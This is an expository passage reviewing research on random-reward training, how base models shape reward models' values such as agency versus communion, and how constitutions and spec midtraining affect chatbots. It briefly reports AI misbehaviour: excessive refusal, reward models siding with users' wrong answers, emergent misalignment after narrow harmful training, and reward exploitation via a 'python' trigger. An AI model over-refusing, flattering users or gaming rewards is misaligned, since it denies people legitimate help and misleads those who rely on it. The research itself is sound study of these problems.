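One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of each word or word fragment. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This might favour whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning through a problem in computer code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give good reasons to doubt this. When they trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, the limit never applied to more than 0.2% of the fragments. Performance often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculate that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

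Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on random rewards might then just help the model recall answers it had memorised. Gupta and Joshi support this by citing a benchmark the model could not have seen, on which only correct rewards gave stable gains.

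Chen and colleagues reply that a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger model also gained from random rewards, while a smaller Qwen model that may have been contaminated didn't gain as much. They acknowledge that the Llama model's predecessors also showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, which makes the Llama result weaker evidence.

Their own explanation is that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards deprive the correct answers of an average advantage of

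n × (G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula alone doesn't favour strong models. Chen and colleagues add that strong models lose less through rewards for wrong answers. But the average loss equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards don't push a model towards correct answers. The argument helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

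In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) held the quality of the answers constant by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more carefully chosen text.

| Source of the stored answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
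|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Both versions gave the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so this can't explain why the later version gained more. Something in the later version's weights made it respond differently. The problems were synthetic arithmetic questions, so memorised test answers can't be the whole explanation either.

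The results varied widely between runs. In a separate experiment, the later version gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, such as one that rose from 13.5% to 80%. The averages are a fairer measure because picking the best run requires the correct answers, which are supposed to be excluded from the placebo.

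They also replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%. So a prompt can guide learning even when neither the question nor the reward is informative.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 maths problems. When it trained on 10,000 varied requests from chatbot users, its score barely improved on one maths test and fell on another. Random rewards harmed a version of OLMo 3 even when it trained on 100 maths problems. Its accuracy on school-level maths fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge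 and following instructions fell by only two or three points. The sets of maths problems were also a hundred times smaller than the set of chatbot requests, so the model saw each prompt far more often, and this repetition may have contributed to the difference.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Chen and colleagues also mention work by Oertell and colleagues, who did not find consistent gains and attributed the reported ones to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. The experiments from late 2026 make it hard to attribute all the gains to clipping or contamination, but they don't identify the mechanism. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the direction of any improvement has to come from the starting model and the prompts.

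### What would carry over from mathematics to values

All these experiments concern mathematics, where a model can know how to solve a problem and still often get it wrong. Training on random rewards may make a method the model already has more reliable. Values have no answer key, and none of these experiments shows that random rewards make a chatbot kinder or more honest. Experiments on values therefore shouldn't be expected to show gains of the same size, but they still need a control.

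Suppose training on people's preferences makes a chatbot choose the gentle answer 12 percentage points more often, and training on random rewards raises it by 8. If the two effects add up, the preferences would account for about 4 of the 12 points. The effects may not add up, because informative rewards can change the model in ways that random ones never would. The 4-point difference would also have to exceed the noise floor.

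When a separate reward model scores the answers, the investigator can randomise either the rewards themselves or the labels used to train the reward model, and the results have to be interpreted differently. If every answer gets a fresh random reward, no answer has a higher expected reward than another. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy is then the starting policy, so any lasting change comes from the training process. A reward model trained on random labels gives the same arbitrary score each time it sees a given answer, so the policy can learn to produce answers that score highly.

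Wu tested part of this second case by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and using reward models to select the best. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers' scores rose, even under the models trained with 50% flips. The clean reward model rated the answers selected by those models no better than random picks. This shows how far the selections departed from the clean model's ranking, but not whether people would have agreed with that ranking.

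Such consistent errors can be much more harmful than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that scored 72% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. In a controlled arithmetic task, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded a single trigger, "python", reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. An investigator who wants to know what people's labels contributed to a chatbot's values should therefore run both controls and compare the real training with each separately.

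## Changing the starting model while the preference data stay the same

To measure the prior effect, an investigator can train reward models from different starting models, using the same comparisons and training settings, and compare their scores for the same answers. The disagreement over "Love" and "Freedom" led to the most thorough test of this kind.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, symbols and fragments of computer code. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten public reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Gemma scored about 256,000 answers, and one built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000. This method, called exhaustive token search, is certain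 to find a reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling might miss.

The two reward models that disagreed over "Love" and "Freedom" were among the ten. The Gemma-based one gave its top score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and also ranked "wonder" and "hope" highly. The Llama-based one ranked versions of "freedom" in the first three places, with a top score of 3.36, but "LOVE" came fourth with 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.11 points means a 53% chance of preferring "freedom", so this reward model hardly separates the two words. The other words on its list, which include "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience", are better evidence that the two reward models differ.

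The ten reward models form 45 pairs, and the researchers measured how similarly the two models in each pair ranked the tokens. The later study by Christian and colleagues reports that sharing a starting model explained 27% of the variance in this similarity. This figure is hard to interpret because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and held places 2, 3 and 5 on the RewardBench leaderboard, while the six Llama-based ones had at most 8 billion and held places between 10 and 20. When the regression also included leaderboard position, the coefficient for the starting model was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position.

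But adjusting for leaderboard position may remove part of the prior effect, because the starting model partly determines how accurate a reward model is. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 starting models on the same preference data and found that the best ones outperformed Llama models of similar size by up to 14%. So neither the 27% nor the 0.05 is a clean estimate of the prior effect.

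### Agency and communion

One question and two words are a narrow basis for a claim about values. In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals), with words such as "success" and "capability". Another covers communion (relationships with others), with words such as "friends" and "family". They also wrote 54 variants of the original question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For this larger test they scored only words from the lists, since scoring the whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken a lot of compute.

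For the positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts. A model that scored certain words highly whatever the question wouldn't show this reversal.

The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations), were between 0.40 and 0.43. If both sets of rankings followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen result from the higher-ranking family would rank above one from the other family about 61% of the time. So the families differ on average but overlap a lot. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were more common there too.

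The researchers also tried word lists for five moral concerns (authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity). All five showed differences between the families on the positive prompts, but only care clearly reversed on the negative ones. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both sets of prompts, which may reflect the words themselves more than what the models treat as good. The evidence for agency and communion is better. However, the 54 prompts are close paraphrases and the ten models come from only five developers, so there are fewer independent observations than these counts.

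Comparing model families can also miss leanings that the families share. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues compared its ten reward models with votes from a website where 12,515 visitors had ranked things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. On Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the reward models averaged 0.55 with one another but only 0.29 with the visitors. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Similar preference data might also explain why the models agreed. But most of the models gave higher scores to common English words, and on the "greatest thing" question half of them still did after adjusting for how positive the words were. Swapping one starting model for another won't reveal such a leaning if they all have it.

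### Finding the gap in the starting models themselves

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already be present in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same pattern, including the reversal on negative prompts, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so the difference existed before either company began instruction tuning.

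They also found a way to describe the whole difference between two language models as a reward. Turning round the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that would change model π₁ into model π₂:

r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

As before, the constant c(x) doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt rank. The reward is implicit because nobody trained a reward model to produce it. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the answers with the highest implicit reward are the ones that training would have to encourage most to turn Gemma into Llama.

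The raw formula has a practical problem, which is that it can give huge scores to answers neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ × (π₁ + π₂) × (log π₂ − log π₁)

The following made-up probabilities show the effect of this mixture-weighted score.

| Answer | Probability in π₁ | Probability in π₂ | Log ratio | Weighted score |
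|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 1% | 40% | 3.69 | 0.76 |
| "Love" | 60% | 5% | −2.48 | −0.81 |
| Stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

Ranking by log ratio alone would make the piece of code the most important difference between the two models, but weighting reduces its score almost to zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words connected with authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those ten words had the highest weighted scores. The researchers then compared the original Gemma with Llama. "Freedom" was at one end of the ranking and "Love" was near the other, just ahead of a symbol for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

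The gap also grew with model size. When each Gemma model was compared with the same small Llama model, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 for the smallest Gemma to 1.29 for the largest. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models differ more in their values, because they may just be more certain of their favourite answer. In the table above, reducing the first model's probability of "Freedom" from 1% to 0.01% would raise the score from 0.76 to 1.66, even though the model would almost never give that answer in either case.

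A starting model's probabilities may also fail to predict how it will behave after fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with a method meant to build a desired character into the model from the beginning. On a test of conduct before fine-tuning, the ordinary model scored 49.3% and the other scored 52.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the same fine-tuning, they scored 55.2% and 66.7%, respectively.

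### Retraining with identical data and settings

The public reward models differed in size, data and training method, so Christian and colleagues also ran the crossed experiment mentioned earlier, with identical settings throughout. The starting models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used two datasets, with about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback.

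In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and levelled off about a third of the way through training. The comparisons clearly had an effect, because each reward model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model came to rate agency words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rate "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

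The levelling-off doesn't show that further data could not have closed the gap. Each step used 16 comparisons, so the models had seen about 51,000 when the gap stopped narrowing. Training made two passes through the 77,000 comparisons, so three quarters of the remaining steps repeated pairs that the models had already seen. The runs with different amounts of data are a better guide. In those, more data did reduce the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

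One way to think about this is to treat the prior as if it were worth some number of comparisons, N. If the learner averages its prior with n real comparisons, the remaining gap is

N / (N + n)

of the original. With N = 30,000, for example, 70% of the gap would remain after 13,000 comparisons and 22% after 106,000. A gap that shrinks steadily as fresh data arrive is consistent with a prior that the data gradually outweigh.

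A reward model built on a third starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its preference didn't weaken during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, grew. The gaps between the Qwen-based model and the other two remained after about 100,000 comparisons. One possible reason is that the comparisons carried little information about agency and communion in the form in which Qwen represents them. If so, more comparisons of the same kind would not close the gaps.

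The researchers also examined public reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the gap between Gemma and Llama was still striking. But that team had added a penalty to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which probably also preserves other things learned in pretraining. The result therefore doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to close the gap under ordinary training.

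For this outcome and the smaller datasets, the prior effect seems much larger than the data effect. But the comparison is somewhat tilted toward that result. Skywork and Unified Feedback are both general preference datasets, and there is no reason to expect the people or models behind them to disagree about love and freedom, while Gemma and Llama differ in pretraining text, architecture, size and later tuning.

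### Weaknesses of the design

One-word answers make an exhaustive search possible, but they are unlike the paragraphs that raters usually compare. A reward model has little relevant data when it scores a single word, so its prior should have more influence than usual. The same two reward models might agree much more about ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues (2025) also searched for high-scoring strings of several tokens and found similar themes, such as "LIFE" and "LOVE". But their two- and three-token searches used a Gemma-based model, so they don't test whether the difference between the families persists in longer answers.

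The controlled runs trained the models with low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a restricted correction to them. For a 3,000 by 3,000 grid of weights, the rank-32 correction used here has 192,000 adjustable numbers instead of nine million, or about 2%. This restriction may have kept each reward model closer to its starting point than full training would have. The gap also appears in the public reward models, whose developers used a variety of methods, but some of those methods may have involved the same restriction.

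Two models trained with identical settings may not learn equally well from the data. A learning rate that suits Gemma may be too low for Llama, which would then keep more of its prior. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each starting model separately. Using identical settings and tuning each model separately are both reasonable, but they measure slightly different things. An investigator could report both results, or compare reward models when they reach the same accuracy on held-out comparisons.

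The starting models had already been through instruction tuning, which often includes human feedback, so part of this "prior" may have come from earlier raters. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so such feedback can't be the whole explanation, though it could have strengthened or weakened the pattern. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from either pretrained Llama 3.1 8B or its instruction-tuned version. The choice of starting model had a large effect on safety accuracy and a very small effect on chat accuracy. On the safety part of RewardBench, accuracy was 64.7% from the pretrained version and 84.6% from the tuned one. On ordinary chat, the figures were 93.9% and 95.3%.

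The training curves also come from a single prompt, and the study reports no repeated runs with different seeds. The direction of the gap is believable because it appears in many other models, but we don't know how precisely these runs measure its size.

### Whether other studies find the same thing

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a crossed design to study how chatbots balance honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The chatbot chooses among eight answers, such as calling it "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers adapted a psychological model in which the chance of each remark depends on three goals:

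P(remark) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression))

The third goal is for the listener to see the speaker as striking a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The researchers used a chatbot's choices to estimate the three weights and that balance.

Researchers trained Qwen and Llama chatbots on two preference datasets with two training methods, covering all eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen consistently gave more weight to information and less to making an impression than Llama did, and these differences persisted. The data also had visible effects. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-written judgements, raised the weight on information, while training on human comparisons from Anthropic raised the weight on kindness.

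Murthy and colleagues suggest that the starting model may matter more than the dataset, but their design probably understates the data effect. One of their two training methods, PPO, uses a separate reward model. They used the same one throughout, so changing the dataset didn't change the reward, and its developers had already trained it on parts of both datasets. With PPO, all four chatbots ended up projecting a similar balance between honesty and kindness. With the other method, which learns directly from the comparisons, Qwen and Llama still differed on that measure. A shared reward model may therefore make different chatbots more alike, though it has a prior of its own, in this case one built on Llama 3.

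*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication from that year, though it concerns flaws in judgement more than values. It tested public reward models, including two with the same Skywork training but different starting models. A third had the same starting model as one of these but came from the Allen Institute for AI. The first measure below is how often a reward model favoured a user's wrong answer on questions it could otherwise get right. The second is the correlation between how confident it preferred an answer to sound and whether that answer was correct.

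| Starting model | Training | Sided with a wrong user | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork | 31% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork | 24% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute | 58% | 0.27 |

Changing the starting model moved the first measure by 7 points, while changing the training moved it by 27. For the second measure, the starting model made the larger difference, 0.17 against 0.08. The comparison isn't clean, because the two developers' methods differed in more than their data, and nobody had trained a Qwen model with the Allen Institute's method, which would have completed the two-by-two design. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to assume that the result for agency and communion applies to everything a reward model learns.

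*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also finds that both the starting model and the training data matter. It examines models that become harmful in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The models' internal activity before that training predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in their later scores, but the same starting model gave different results when trained on different narrow datasets.

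### Changing only one part of the starting model

Replacing Gemma with Llama changes many things at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) isolates one of them, the pretraining text, by varying how much of it discusses AI systems behaving well or badly. After the same later training, a model that had read extra material about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Extra material about badly behaved AI also made the model less misaligned than the ordinary one. Pretraining text can therefore affect a model even after later training, but its content doesn't always predict the direction of the effect.

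Eisenstein and colleagues made an even smaller change in 2023, altering only the random seed and keeping the corpus and architecture the same. Their reward models from different pretraining runs often selected different answers despite almost equal accuracy. When one reward model selected its highest-scoring answer from several, others from the same pretraining run scored that answer higher than those from different runs did. This difference persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' scores for the policy's answers agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and agreement was lowest between models from different pretraining runs.

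Some of the disagreement between any two starting models is therefore due to chance in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't measure agency or communion, so their work can't show how large this chance variation is for those values. Nobody could repeat Llama's pretraining to find out, but an investigator could measure the variation in small models that differ only in their seeds.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

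Most of the doubts about the controlled runs would be fairly cheap to settle, since the models have only two or three billion parameters.

| Change to the experiment | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Repeat every run with several seeds and score all 54 prompts | Whether the remaining gaps exceed the noise floor |
| Update all the weights | Whether low-rank adaptation kept the gap open |
| Start from the pretrained versions | How much earlier instruction tuning contributed |
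| Replace the second pass with fresh comparisons | Whether the gap levelled off because the data repeated |
| Train on the same 630,000 comparisons without the extra penalty | Whether that penalty preserved the gap |
| Score full answers that express agency or communion | Whether the gap matters outside one-word answers |

Public models already allow a rough version of the third test. *SteerRM* (2026) lists an Allen Institute reward model that began from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and describes it as the counterpart of one that began from the base version. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) is a useful template for the first test. It takes models with different patterns of cognitive bias, swaps the instruction data between them, and repeats the fine-tuning with several seeds. The biases varied slightly more from seed to seed than factual knowledge did, which suggests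 that measuring noise on accuracy would underestimate the noise in values.

These runs would not show whether the preference data had overruled the prior on agency and communion or had contained little about them. Showing that requires a positive control, like the one suggested for the raters from four countries. Here, the control would add a few thousand comparisons between answers that favour independence and answers that favour close relationships. If the Gemma, Llama and Qwen reward models learned to predict these choices but still differed on new answers of the same kind, the case for prior dominance would be much stronger.

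## Testing how much a written constitution decides

With a constitution, people contribute a text instead of a set of choices, and a language model has to interpret it. The prior enters through the model's own understanding of words like "harmful" and its habits for cases the text doesn't cover. An investigator can measure the data effect by changing the text and keeping the model, and the prior effect by changing the model and keeping the text.

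The results depend on how the constitution reaches the model. A developer can put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The developer can also train the model, either on labels from a feedback model that applies the constitution or on documents that discuss it. Experiments with prompts take little compute because they leave the weights unchanged. But only the prompted model has the constitution in its input when it answers, so success with a prompt doesn't guarantee that training on the same text would work.

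| Test | What stays the same | What it measures | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the text | The model | The data effect | Trained and prompted |
| Change the model | The text | The prior effect | Mostly prompted, plus a small comparison of six trained models |
| Use an irrelevant, shuffled or inverted text | The model and the amount of text | How far the effect depends on what the text means | Trained, with unrelated or inverted documents |
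| Recover the text from the judgements | The judgements | Whether they contain enough information to identify the principles | Prompted |

### A public constitution and a company's

The cleanest test of changing a constitution's text in trained models comes from Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 100% in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.50. They kept the statements that scored above about 0.72, leaving 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic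 was using at the time.

They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback about helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds.

| Measure | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
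| Harm (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with an especially large drop for disability, which the public text emphasised. The two models didn't differ measurably in knowledge, mathematics or helpfulness. Their opinions most resembled those of the same American political groups, although the public model was two to three points less similar to every group, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. The 22-point gap in the last row means raters preferred one model in about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which one they found safer, because the paper's table labels the score harmfulness and its text calls it harmlessness.

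The public constitution contained little that could have moved the model to the left or right, because about half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions and the scoring rule had removed the statements on which the two groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues also trained both models on the same harmful prompts, which may seldom have raised the issues on which the texts differed. The unchanged political leaning therefore does not show that the starting model's existing values outweighed the public's views.

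The lower bias scores are better evidence that the text had an effect, but they come from a single pair of models. Using the same seed for both doesn't remove the noise, because different labels change the course of training. The researchers also report differences in individual answers. For example, the public model explained the evidence that the moon landing was real, while the other declined to answer. They wrote these prompts to draw out differences, so the answers don't measure how often the constitution matters in ordinary use.

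### Fifty-eight principles against fifteen

A long constitution may have little more effect than a short one if many of its principles lead to the same choices. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained one version of Llama 3 8B on all 58 principles of an Anthropic constitution and another on only 15 of them. The researchers chose the 15 by having a language model apply every principle to 300 conversations, then using the correlations between the resulting choices to drop redundant principles. They trained both versions on 11,230 conversations about harm, drawing principles at random from the relevant list.

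To measure how well the trained models followed the constitution, another language model compared their answers to 300 new prompts with the original model's answers, one principle at a time. A win rate of 0.5 means that the trained and original models did equally well.

| Measure | Original model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all principles | – | 0.455 | 0.459 |
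| Win rate on avoiding aggression | – | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Win rate on putting humanity first | – | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Resistance to misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

The win rates varied widely between principles but hardly at all between the two constitutions. With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.03. On the principles the two models followed best and worst, their win rates never differed by more than 0.06, which could easily be chance. The similarity may mean that the other 43 principles were redundant, or that the model applying the principles tended to pick the same answers whichever principle it received. Training a third model with the single principle "Choose the response that provides the better answer" would help to separate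 these explanations.

Training made the answers slightly worse overall when judged by the constitution's own principles, since the average win rate was below one half. The trained models did well on narrow principles about avoiding something and badly on broad ones about benefiting humanity. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear, specific rules more easily. The training data may also be responsible, because choosing between two existing answers to a harmful request offers many more chances to learn caution than to learn what benefits humanity.

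### One text in ten models

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with each of four system prompts, without training the models. One prompt had no constitution. The others contained the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, World Health Organization guidance on AI for health, or a simple safety instruction based on "first, do no harm". Each model answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 more general questions about medical ethics. The other nine models then scored its answers from 0 to 2 on respect for patients' autonomy, avoidance of harm, beneficence (promoting people's welfare) and justice.

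On the clinical dilemmas, beneficence averaged 1.89 without a constitution and between 1.87 and 1.93 with one. Justice rose more, from 1.36 to 1.53 with the WHO text. But beneficence could rise by only 0.11 points before reaching the maximum of 2, so its stability doesn't show that the models' priors outweighed the text. A prompt that gave beneficence a low priority would be a better test, because the score could fall much further than it could rise.

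The variance calculation from the two-by-two example also works for the 40 overall scores on the dilemmas. The choice of model explains 57% of the variance, the choice of constitution 9%, and the interaction between them 34%. The constitution's share is this low largely because of one unusual model. The WHO text raised the overall scores of nine models but cut Llama 3 8B's from 1.57 to 1.25. Without Llama 3 8B, the constitution's share rises to 34%, while the share explained by the choice of model falls to 46% and the interaction's to 20%.

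Llama 3 8B's scores fell on all four principles, which looks more like a general decline in its answers than a change in its ethical priorities. But the same text slightly raised its score on the general questions. Testing it with an irrelevant prompt of the same length would show whether any long instructions before a dilemma lower its scores.

The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of the text on values. An answer gets full marks for justice only if it deals with fairness explicitly. The WHO text stresses equal access to care, so it could raise scores partly by leading answers to mention fairness, even if their advice stays the same. Yang and colleagues validated the scores against three human annotators, but that doesn't settle the question if the annotators used the same criteria.

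### Where a text leaves room for interpretation

A constitution controls a model's behaviour least when two of its principles conflict and it doesn't rank them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, searched systematically for such cases. They used 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations to generate over 300,000 requests, each setting two values against each other. One request, about whether an internet provider should charge poor rural customers less, set social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

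The researchers sent the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, the split was much wider, with some models favouring a value and others opposing it. These figures are a poor guide to how often models disagree in normal use, because the researchers wrote the requests to be difficult.

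Five of the models came from OpenAI, which calls its published constitution the Model Spec. All five violated it at once 5 to 13 times more often on requests where models disagreed widely. Many of these cases involved contradictions in the text. For example, under one principle, the model should assume that users have good intentions, but safety rules may require it to refuse a risky request even if the user has a plausible research purpose. The model then has to break one of the two, and something outside the text determines which.

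Zhang and colleagues also kept the text and the answers the same and changed the interpreter. They had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec. The three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each model had approved 80% of the answers, any two would be expected to agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean that they agreed on 81%. In one case, Gemini marked an answer that pushed back against a user's request as compliant, citing a principle about acting like a conscientious employee. Claude marked the same answer as a violation because the user had only asked for a permitted rewrite of a text.

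These three models are well over a year old, and newer ones may agree more. But a developer using one of them as a feedback model would have obtained different training labels from the same constitution depending on which one they used. Rewriting the disputed principles would be a useful further test. If agreement rose, the original wording had left the decision to the model interpreting it.

The differences between companies are much harder to interpret. Claude models refused problematic requests up to seven times as often as others, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ in constitution, pretraining data, starting model and training method. Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the differences to the specifications alone. Most of their judges were also Claude models. To measure the effect of the text, one company would have to train the same starting model on both constitutions,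 as Huang and colleagues did.

### Reading the reasons before the examples

A constitution can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a midtraining stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model reads many machine-written documents about its constitution. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text and are meant to teach the model the principles and the reasons for them before it sees any examples of the desired behaviour.

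In their simplest experiment, the researchers used example chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordable things, prefer American things, or just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

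The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly. The results covered four training seeds per condition.

Bayes' rule explains how both the documents and the examples could matter. Suppose that, without any documents, a learner gives a 10% probability that the assistant values affordability, 10% that it favours America, and 80% that it has neither value and picks cheeses at random. After the affordability documents, these probabilities are 30%, 10% and 60%. The learner then sees three choices of cream cheese, which are certain under either value but have a one in eight chance under random choice.

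| | Belief in affordability before the cheese | Belief in affordability after the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 10% | 33% |
| Affordability documents | 30% | 63% |

Choosing cream cheese makes affordability more plausible in both rows, but it doesn't help the learner decide between affordability and America. The odds between those two stay at one to one without the documents and three to one with them, however many times the assistant picks cream cheese. The examples alone don't determine the value, and the documents supply the prior that does. This prior is also a human contribution if people wrote the specification.

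### Trying the cheese experiment on six models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They pointed out that documents praising affordability might make a model favour cheap things whether or not it sees the cheese. To find out whether the documents changed how the model learned from the examples, they calculated the interaction for each trait T:

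T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

In the made-up table, this is 63 − 33 − 30 + 10 = 10 percentage points. Their results, with the trait scores converted to points, were as follows.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
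| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

The average is about 5 points for affordability and 6 for America. Six of the twelve interactions were clearly above zero, a seventh was marginal, and the other five could have been due to chance. The same documents and examples therefore had quite different effects depending on the starting model. Baines and colleagues used one seed per condition and had to reconstruct some of the materials, so part of the variation may be noise.

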